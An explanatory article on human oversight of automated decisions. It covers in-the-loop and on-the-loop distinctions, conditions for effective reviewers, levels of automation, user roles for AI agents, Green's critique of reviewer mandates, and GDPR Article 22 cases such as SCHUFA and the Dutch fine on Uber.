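# Human oversight, human agency and due process in AI systems: how to keep people in control of automated decisions

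## What human oversight of automated decisions means

Human oversight means monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. Somebody has to assign that work, because having people present does not ensure that it gets done. Public agencies, banks, employers and hospitals now use software to score, sort or settle cases that officials and professionals once judged alone. Many laws and guidelines respond to the resulting worries by calling for a person to supervise, but what that person can do varies greatly.

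### A benefit request, scored and signed off

In the United Kingdom, people who make a new claim for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance on their first payment. Because some requests are fraudulent, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a machine learning model on them. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the DWP's public record of the tool, an employee reviews the available information on each request the model rates as high risk, then approves or declines it. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, counted about a million people profiled by the model in one year.

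This office's process illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. Passing the request from the model to a person is called a referral, and the employee who checks it is the reviewer. If the reviewer concludes that the flag is wrong and pays, this is called an override. A false positive is an honest request that the model flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent one that it does not flag. EU law does not bind the DWP, but it supplies many of the terms. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it.

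An automated decision is one that software makes, or in practice settles, without a person judging the case. The DWP says its model makes none, and calls the human decision "the ultimate safeguard". Whether that is right depends on how the employee reviews the case. People tend to follow a machine's output, or stop checking it, because a machine produced it, which is known as automation bias. The EU's data protection watchdog, the EDPS, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because it came from the system. The model's flag can also affect an honest claimant before any reviewer opens the file, because the claimant may wait longer for the money. The DWP says it analyses that delay.

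### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" came to AI from several fields, which may be why people use it so loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses are used for further training.

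*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the loop metaphor with a causal test, which is whether the process would produce a decision if the person did nothing. If not, the person is in the loop and works like a gate. If the system decides by default, but the person can prevent, change or reverse the result, the person is on the loop and works like a switch.

Suppose the benefit office's software drafts refusals. If it holds each one until an official approves it, the official is in the loop. If it sends each one after an hour unless the official cancels it, the official is on the loop. When the official is off sick, no refusals go out under the first arrangement, but all of them do under the second. Baum and Laux argue that moving from approval to veto is a change of kind, although it looks like just one more step on the numbered scales engineers have long used to rank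 automation.

When nobody is in either position, people are out of the loop. The usual reason for this design, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, is that people sometimes lack the expertise, local knowledge or reaction time to respond well. One machine can combine all these arrangements. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. Even with emergency braking, a person may be able to adjust the thresholds beforehand and revise them later, which Baum and Laux count as a form of control in advance.

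A person whose sign-off is required is in the loop, even if signing off becomes routine. Baum and Laux therefore conclude that being in the loop does not by itself amount to oversight. An official who must click "approve" on every refusal, and does so without reading, is necessary to the process but does not supervise it. A well-prepared official with a working veto may protect claimants better.

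### Monitoring, intervening and the three layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. This working definition came out of a 2025 seminar across computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Success is measured by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, rather than by the number of reviews completed.

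Monitoring means comparing what the system does with a benchmark, such as an error threshold or a legal standard. It can fail because the relevant information never reaches the overseer, or because the overseer doesn't notice it or misreads it. To intervene, an overseer may reverse a single decision, halt the process, refer a case to someone more senior, or have the model retrained.

Gaube and colleagues set out three goals for this work, each more demanding than the one before:

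- **Handover.** People take over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In the benefit office, the model goes down and staff process requests by hand.
- **Error detection.** The system is running and its output looks normal, but a reviewer notices that this particular flag is wrong.
- **Synergy.** Reviewers reverse the wrong flags and leave the right ones standing, so that people and model together do better than either would alone.

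Synergy is hardest to achieve because needless overrides also count against the reviewer. A reviewer who overturns every fraud flag will correct every false positive, but will also approve payments to all the fraudsters the system flagged.

Oversight also varies with what the overseer examines. Real-time oversight concerns single outputs, like the request on the employee's screen. Systemic oversight concerns the system's behaviour over many cases, as in the DWP's regular statistical checks for unfair treatment. Compliance oversight means checking whether the whole arrangement meets its legal and contractual obligations, and whoever does it needs the authority to force a change. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential, since it is the last chance to act before a decision takes effect. A monthly audit comes too late to get last month's claimant her rent money on time.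 But a reviewer who sees forty files a week is unlikely to discover that the model flags one group of claimants twice as often as another, because that pattern shows up only in aggregate figures.

Dividing oversight among several people can blur responsibility. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they mapped the roles around a hiring system with two designated overseers. It is at least as common for one person to hold two roles. Gaube and colleagues readily accept this, as when a radiologist uses a diagnostic tool, overrides its mistake on one patient, and reports the pattern to those who maintain the tool. Baum and Laux are more cautious, because a person who has to act for the process to run is part of what needs overseeing and may lose the distance that criticism requires. They propose placing an independent overseer at another layer and designing the system to reveal disagreements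 between the operator and an independent benchmark. Their worry seems well founded in a benefit office, where the employee who must clear the queue is also supposed to notice when something is wrong with it.

### What an effective overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the aim of reducing risk and derives four conditions that must all hold for an overseer to be effective. A person can reliably avert a harm only if an available action would avert it, they know about both the danger and the action, they are able to carry the action through, and they want to do so.

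Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems. A "pseudo-option", such as a broken stop button, does not count. In the benefit office, an override that a manager routinely reverses would be a pseudo-option. Something similar happened in Poland, where the public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

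Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which interventions exist. A reviewer who sees only the words "high risk" does not know enough, and neither does one who has the full file but is unaware that the address shared by thirty claimants is a homeless hostel.

Self-control means that the overseer can choose any available course of action and follow through. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A benefits official on the two-hundredth file of the day may have all the necessary powers and facts and still not be exercising judgment. Workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) suggest that volume alone can have this effect. Participants had twenty minutes to check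 an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or just under fifteen seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone's interests. An overseer can fail this condition through malice or ordinary pressure at work. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices over the discrepancies. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many passed them without proper review because performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy. The EDPS classes this as a failure of intentions, which is fair if that includes the intentions of the people who set the targets.

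Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. So an official who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a wrongful refusal is not morally responsible for failing to prevent it, even if her name is on the letter. Legal responsibility is separate and varies between areas of law. People seem to notice when they are in that position. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one.

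All four conditions come in degrees. Sterz and colleagues call an overseer effective when she meets them well enough for the context, but they do not specify how well that is.

### What oversight is for

Reducing risk is only one reason to want a person involved. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles a lawmaker might intend for that person, including slowing a process and preserving jobs. For decisions about individuals, four purposes recur.

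The most obvious benefit of human oversight is fewer errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that, without human involvement, accused people of benefit fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and then began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer had taken part, 44% were wrong, which is still a dreadful error rate. The two figures come from different sets of cases, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure how much the reviewers helped.

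A second purpose is discretion. A rule can be right in general but wrong in a particular case. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a medical risk score that assumes blood transfusions are available, applied to a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A third purpose is respect for the person judged. The strong form of this argument holds that letting a machine decide something important about a person treats them as an object, so they are owed a human decider regardless of the outcome. A weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, values the human decider for what she can do, such as hear the claimant's side or give reasons. Lastly, people want someone to answer for the decision. That is reasonable if the official had the power, information and time to decide otherwise, but an official who lacked any of these is only there to take the blame.

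These purposes can conflict. In a hypothetical example, software decides 90 of 100 benefit cases correctly, and a conscientious reviewer corrects 4 of its 10 mistakes but wrongly overturns 8 of its correct results. A person has then decided every case, but only 86 are right, four fewer than with the software alone. Evidence suggests that this can happen in practice. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse overall than the better of the two alone. The combination did bring gains where the AI alone had not outperformed the people.

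Sterz and colleagues see no inherent conflict, at least at first inspection, between reducing risk and the other aims. Crootof and colleagues think a regulator may knowingly accept worse performance for the sake of another value, and their view seems stronger here. The reviewer in the invented example has succeeded if her purpose was to have a human make the decision, but failed if it was to make decisions accurate, and nobody can tell which until the agency states that purpose.

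### Two senses of human agency

Writing on oversight uses the word "agency" for two different things. One is the overseer's real power over the system. The EDPS lists agency in this sense among the conditions for effective oversight and explains it as the ability to override when appropriate. This is a looser use than that of Sterz and colleagues, whose third condition concerns the overseer's control over her own conduct. Overseers commonly lack power over the system. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

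The other sense is the affected person's power over their own life. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises the oversight literature for usually focusing on the professional who operates the system, and asks whether the person being judged can still understand, question and reshape the judgment. A benefit office could give its reviewers all four conditions and still leave a claimant unaware that software had scored her. The DWP does give claimants some recourse, since someone refused an advance can ask again, and the refusal does not automatically cause the wider claim to fail. But claimants cannot dispute a flag they don't know about, and Big Brother Watch accuses officials of fighting to keep the details of these tools from the public.

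Due process is the fair procedure owed to someone before or after a decision against them. It protects agency in this second sense through notice, reasons, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Ji doubts that ways of reversing a decision are enough by themselves, because they usually begin after the system's definitions of need, merit or risk have been set. For example, a claimant may successfully argue that she is not high risk without ever getting to ask why the office measures risk the way it does.

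## Deciding how much to automate and what people keep

When an organisation decides what to hand over to software, it also settles how it will measure need or risk, well before any claimant could object. It can leave the work with its staff, automate part of it or automate all of it, and this choice limits what any reviewer can do later. Engineers have ranked these options since the 1970s, at first for remotely controlled machines. Critics of government software raise the more basic question of whether an agency should use it for a given decision at all.

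### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known ranking comes from research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate such vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely, and set out ten ways of dividing the work between a person and a computer. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, lists ten levels in general terms. From least to most automated, the system:

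1. offers no help;
2. offers a complete set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one option;
5. carries out an action if the person approves it;
6. gives the person a limited time to veto an action, then carries it out;
7. acts, then informs the person;
8. acts, and informs the person only on request;
9. acts, and informs the person only if the system rates this as necessary;
10. acts without any human involvement.

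In a benefit office, software at level 4 recommends a refusal and an official issues it. At level 5 she is "in the loop", and the software issues the refusal only if she approves it. At level 6 she is "on the loop", and the software issues the refusal unless she vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards she learns of a refusal only after it has gone out, and at level 8 she is told only if she asks.

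A single number is too coarse to describe automation in most jobs, though. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. A designer can set a different level of automation for each. The benefit office's software might collect bank records and compute a fraud score with no human involvement, leave the decision to an official, and stop the payment automatically if she decides it should end.

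Software chooses what the official in that design reads and how the information is combined, even though she appears to be in charge. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites experiments on simulated court decisions in which judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a risk score, without noticing the shift. An agency that automates everything except the final decision therefore probably leaves people with less control than it thinks.

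When people perform a set of actions as a single practised routine, the FAA advises automating the whole routine or none of it, because automating only part of it brings no advantage and may make performance worse.

Higher levels of automation can make it harder for people to take over when the automation fails. In a simulation with thirty people, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that automating the carrying-out of actions helped most in normal conditions but made recovery from automation failures harder. In simulated air traffic control, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* that people using less automation were faster to resolve conflicts the automation had missed. A level chosen for its performance in normal conditions may therefore be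 the wrong one if people also have to step in when the automation fails.

### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. The user may join in at any of these steps or at none, so a scale built around a single action fits agents poorly. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents by the role left to the user. They illustrate five roles with the same model, tools, computer and request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

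As an *operator*, the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. As a *collaborator*, the user edits a plan the agent has drafted, delegates the reading to the agent, keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's work at any moment. As a *consultant*, the user advises while the agent leads. The agent asks which literature to explore further and revises its work in response to comments, but the user may have no direct way to edit the output or take control.

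The agent contacts an *approver* only when it hits an obstacle or needs a sign-off, for instance when a website asks for a password. It asks an approver to confirm a report format it has already picked, rather than asking what the report should look like, as it would with a consultant. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver role for tasks with many small decisions where mistakes have minor consequences. They worry that approvers will lose interest and rubber-stamp requests, which is a real problem with permission prompts. They think the observer role's risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, with exceptions for closed test environments and for material so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse.

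They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. If that is right, a better model is not by itself a reason to reduce the user's role from consultant to observer. They also separate autonomy from the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision and do very little damage. Limiting an agent's tools gives a benefit office a second way to prevent harm, and perhaps a more dependable one, since an agent with no access to the payment system cannot stop anyone's payments even if the official is inattentive.

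An approval step may not lower the risk much. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn revenue alone with one that needs only a simple approval from its user, and conclude that the two are similarly risky. They propose that an outside body test agents and issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting. The tester would start with no user involvement and increase it each round until the agent passed its tasks. An agent given a new tool would need its certificate renewed.

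For now, buyers have little public information about the safety of AI agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which included only agents that gave the user a collaborator's role or a smaller one. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries.

Role names can also mislead. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng's five user roles to sort a company's own agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares those roles with an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead of the user's. On the older scale, an AI "consultant" works only when a person calls on it, but on Feng's, the agent takes the lead when the user is a "consultant". Two readers could therefore take a company policy that allows agents "up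 to consultant level" to mean nearly opposite things.

### Choosing a level

The choice among the ranked options depends mostly on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how much time there is, how many cases arrive, how much discretion they need, and whether a person could detect an error at all.

The FAA's rule on severity is that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4) for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Reversibility needs separate thought, because an office can repay a wrongly stopped benefit in full and still be unable to undo the eviction that followed.

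Before promising human review, an organisation can calculate how many reviewers it would need. If an office makes 50,000 decisions a week and wants ten minutes of attention for each, it needs about 8,300 hours of review, or some 240 reviewers working 35 hours a week. With only 24 reviewers, each decision would get about one minute, whether or not the office has stated that limit. Monitoring a system instead of reviewing individual cases also takes staff, since the FAA advises against pure monitoring for longer than 20 minutes at a stretch.

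Discretion matters because software applies rules fixed in advance. Green accepts that an agency may automate a decision governed by such rules, or a problem of pure prediction, but not a decision in which an official must balance conflicting goals in light of a person's circumstances. The FAA similarly advises that, in aviation, people should handle tasks that require flexibility in an unpredictable environment.

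Designers can easily overlook whether a reviewer would be able to detect an error. Agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green, following a 1983 paper by Bainbridge on the "ironies of automation", points out that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one. A reviewer can catch a misread income figure by comparing it with the payslip, but she has far less evidence for checking an estimate that an applicant has a 30% chance of default. When nobody could recognise the error in a single file, human review delays the decision without catching the error, so the agency has to test the software over many cases.

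The table applies these criteria to four familiar kinds of decision.

| | Spam filter | Loan refusal | Suspension of benefits for suspected fraud | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity of an error** | Usually low | High | Very high for someone without savings | Injury or death |
| **Reversibility** | Easy while the message is still in the spam folder | Partial: the applicant can reapply, but the house may have gone | Partial: back pay does not undo an eviction | None after a crash |
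| **Time available** | Seconds, though a later check usually does no harm | Days | Days, if payments continue meanwhile | A fraction of a second |
| **Volume** | Enormous | High | Moderate | Rare for any one driver |
| **Need for discretion** | Little | Some, for unusual incomes or histories | Much: an honest mistake can look like fraud | Almost none |
| **Can a person detect the error?** | Yes, if the recipient looks | Wrong facts, yes; a wrong prediction, seldom | Often, with the full file and the claimant's account | Not in time |
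| **Reasonable level** | 8: filter, and show what went where on request | 4 for refusals, higher for clear approvals | 4 at most: suggest which cases to investigate | 7: brake, then inform the driver |
| **What people keep** | The spam folder and the settings | The decision to refuse | The investigation and the decision to stop payment | Testing, thresholds and later revision |

Automatic emergency braking breaks the FAA's rule if severity is the only criterion. The stakes are very high, but no driver could react fast enough to a system that only suggested braking. People can therefore control the system only in advance. Testing matters more as a result, because nobody can correct a badly tuned system during an emergency.

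The loan column has two levels of automation, which a single label such as "AI-assisted lending" would hide. The bank loses money on a wrong approval and finds out when the payments stop. A wrong refusal harms the applicant, but the bank's records don't show the mistake because nobody sees whether the applicant would have repaid. That is a good reason for reviewers to focus on refusals.

In the benefits case, the office can change some of the answers. If it keeps paying during an investigation, the official has days instead of minutes to decide, and a mistaken suspicion may mean little more than an interview for the claimant. However, some fraudulent claimants will be paid for longer. Whether that is acceptable is a policy question, and an office that suspends payments before investigating has also made a policy choice, which is to put the budget first.

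### How many people are living with an error

A small error rate can leave a large number of people in trouble at the same time. If the flow of cases is steady, the number is:

people exposed = decisions per week × share that are wrong × weeks until correction

An office that makes 50,000 decisions a week and gets 99% of them right still makes 500 wrong decisions a week. If appeals take six weeks to decide, the number of people wrongly without money reaches 500 × 6 = 3,000 after six weeks. It then stays there, because 500 people leave the queue each week as another 500 join it.

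This calculation assumes that everyone with a wrong decision appeals at once and wins. Green notes that many people have neither the means nor the knowledge to ask for a human review. If only one in ten does, 50 people a week appeal and the queue holds 300. The other 450 each week never get a correction. After a year there are 23,400 of them, so 23,700 people are living with a wrong decision, including those in the queue. A manager who looked only at the appeals queue would see 300 people and might conclude that the system was working well.

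Halving any of the three factors halves the number of people waiting. An agency that cannot easily cut its model's error rate from 1% to 0.5% might still cut the wait from six weeks to three, and either change would reduce the number waiting from 3,000 to 1,500. A reviewer who caught 40% of the errors before they took effect would reduce it from 3,000 to 1,800, provided she introduced no new errors. Paying people while their appeals are pending leaves the number at 3,000 but removes much of the harm of waiting.

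### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Some governments have decided how much to automate by setting a general rule that agencies may use the software as long as a person stays involved. Green collected 41 documents that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms, including laws, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on two disputed kinds of risk assessment in the United States. Of these, twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

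Green argues that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person just to click approve. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate, and judges in several US jurisdictions frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. Green argues that requiring "meaningful" review helps little, because training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong output more.

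Green also objects that the requirement makes bad systems easier to adopt. Officials can promote a tool as more accurate than people and then, when someone criticises it, point to the person who checks it. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of its jobseeker algorithm, but also called it a mere "second opinion". In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the vendors and the chief more responsible because they chose to use it.

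The Wisconsin Supreme Court ran into the same difficulty in *State v. Loomis*. It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, which seems right. The score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and it must then be good enough to justify changing them.

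Green instead proposes institutional oversight, which moves the scrutiny to the moment of adoption. An agency would have to justify the software in writing before using it. It would first show that the use does not cross a red line, such as the police use of facial recognition that several US cities have banned. Then it would weigh how much discretion the decision needs against how trustworthy the software is. Trustworthiness here means how well the software has performed in open and rigorous tests, given the stakes.

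Green would let software make most or all of the decisions where discretion matters little and the software is trustworthy, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. People would decide alone where discretion matters a lot and the software is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could use software only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. An agency that wants human reviewers would have to test people working with the software before launch, first laypeople in a laboratory and then the practitioners themselves, and keep monitoring the practitioners' overrides afterwards.

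The public, or a body answerable to it, would have to approve the report before the agency could use the software. Under a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, city departments must publish reports on the proposed uses and effects of surveillance technology, and the City Council votes after discussing them at an open meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the notice-and-comment procedure of US administrative law, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

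### Better institutions and ordinary human error

A defender of human oversight can answer that Green's evidence comes largely from badly arranged oversight. Institutions created the pressures on staff in Robodebt and in Poland's employment service, and could also remove those pressures. Baum and Laux's independent overseer would be one way to do this.

Green concedes part of this. An evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors. Asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion can also improve results. Green calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question, which is a much weaker claim than saying people can't oversee software effectively. Green replies that even perfect reviewers would not make an unjust system just, and would make it harder to oppose. This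 is persuasive for police surveillance, where the critics object to the purpose. It is less persuasive for software that checks income figures, because most of the objections there are to mistakes that good reviewers would fix.

The practical disagreement is then fairly narrow. Both sides can want evidence that reviewers are able to do the job, but Green wants it before anyone's benefit depends on them. That seems the right default, since the agency, unlike the claimant, can run a trial. But public approval is also a form of human oversight, and a council can approve a long technical report without examining it properly, much as an official can with an algorithm's flag. There should therefore be evidence that the council can do its job too. Green admits that getting the public to take a real part in governing algorithms remains an open challenge.

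The harder objection is that while the agency waits or turns software down, decisions stay with people, who also make mistakes. Green cites research by Kleinberg and colleagues suggesting that algorithms can make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Other evidence in Green's paper also supports this objection. If judges given the same risk score treat Black defendants more harshly than white ones, removing the score is unlikely to stop them.

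Delay can cause many wrong decisions. Suppose staff get 3% of the 50,000 weekly decisions wrong and the software would get 1% wrong. Each week of review then means 1,000 additional wrong decisions, and a six-month review means 26,000. Green's default for the mixed cases requires proof that the software is worth using but no such proof for the existing process.

Green does not defend the existing process and rejects relying on human judgment for every decision. An agency that declines an algorithm can also still pursue other reforms. The calculation works only if the agency knows its own 3% figure. Supporters of automation often compare a model's measured error rate with a general impression that officials are slow and inconsistent, while opponents often compare the model with an official who has time to read the file. An agency could settle much of this before adoption by testing its staff,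 the software, and the two together on the same sample of past cases, and publishing all three error rates.

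## Meeting the legal tests for real human involvement

Even if such a test favoured the software, the law might not let an agency rely on it alone. Some rules restrict decisions that a machine makes by itself. The main example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Whether an organisation has broken these rules depends on what its staff contributed to the result. Other rules, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, require developers to build systems that people can supervise. A developer can break this kind of rule before the system has affected anyone.

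Meeting a design rule does not guarantee lawful decisions. A recruiting tool may have the clear display and working override that the AI Act requires, but the employer's staff may still accept every rejection it proposes without reading the applications.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, and cutting off someone's earnings has a similarly significant one. Choosing which advertisement a person sees generally does not, as the digital marketing news site PPC Land points out. The EU Court of Justice reads the "right not to be subject to" such decisions as a ban, which binds an organisation whether or not anyone objects.

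*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists three exceptions to Article 22 of the GDPR. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 22 is stricter about sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, and requires explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. Other articles of the GDPR give people rights to information and an explanation.

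Much depends on the word "solely", which the GDPR does not define. In guidance from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities say that token human involvement is not enough. The person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority argued in a March 2025 draft that assessors must also overrule the software when a case warrants it.

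Laux and Ruschemeier still find the requirements unclear, and think outsiders can almost never prove that a person really made a decision. That is a serious weakness, since the organisation holds all the evidence. But the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so a bank with no record of what its reviewers did would struggle to satisfy a regulator.

### When a score is already the decision

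A bank might try to avoid the ban by buying a score from another company and having an employee sign the refusal. The Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant, and a bank then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, an applicant would have to ask the bank for the reasons, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

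In Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, a decision can count as automated whenever the earlier score was decisive, even if the employee who signed it had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company can fully meet the AI Act's oversight duties, make its staff aware of automation bias, and still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

The Court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. Suppose a bank's staff refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. They may be following the score, or they may be reading each applicant's accounts and finding that the score is usually right. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so to show that its staff are reading the accounts, the bank needs evidence that they had other information and used it.

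### The Dutch fine on Uber

The case against Uber, which covers events between 2018 and 2022, did not raise this difficulty, because the Dutch data protection authority found that nobody had reviewed the decisions. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The signs of fraud included accepting trips without intending to complete them and taking unnecessary detours that inflated the fare, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

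The investigation began after 171 French drivers complained through a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, the CNIL, dates the complaint to 2020. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000 for the automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them. According to the CNIL, the reason was the "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations.

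PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion, a little under half of the legal maximum of 4%.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company told Sterling that its policies include human review and a chance for drivers to dispute suspensions. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review, and it denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

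Whether software made the permanent deactivations is a question of fact for the appeal. Uber's defence looks weaker on the temporary ones. A chance to dispute a suspension is one of the safeguards that Article 22 requires when an exception applies, but it does not make the original suspension a human decision. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a person should have reviewed these decisions first. The figure of 126 covers one year and leaves out everyone the software suspended on suspicion of fraud, but it may still help Uber get the fine reduced. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

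The authority found no human involvement, so its decision gives little guidance on how much a reviewer has to do. The case would have been harder if the company had paid someone to click "confirm" on each suspension.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which software may decide alone. According to PPC Land, the new text would explicitly allow an organisation to automate a decision even if a human could make it. This matters most for the contract exception, because a company currently has to argue that automation is necessary for the contract, which is difficult if its own staff could do the work.

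EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the proposal abandons a prohibition that has limited exceptions. PPC Land thinks the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the new text. The finding that Uber told drivers too little would probably have stood.

The member states' governments seem to have resisted the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) notes that an early compromise text in the Council, where those governments negotiate, appeared to drop it. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes that position in some detail without mentioning Article 22, which suggests, but does not prove, that the governments left the article unchanged. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament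 also has a position, and it had none on 25 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree.

### The United Kingdom's version

The United Kingdom has already relaxed its rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, and the new safeguards took effect on 5 February 2026.

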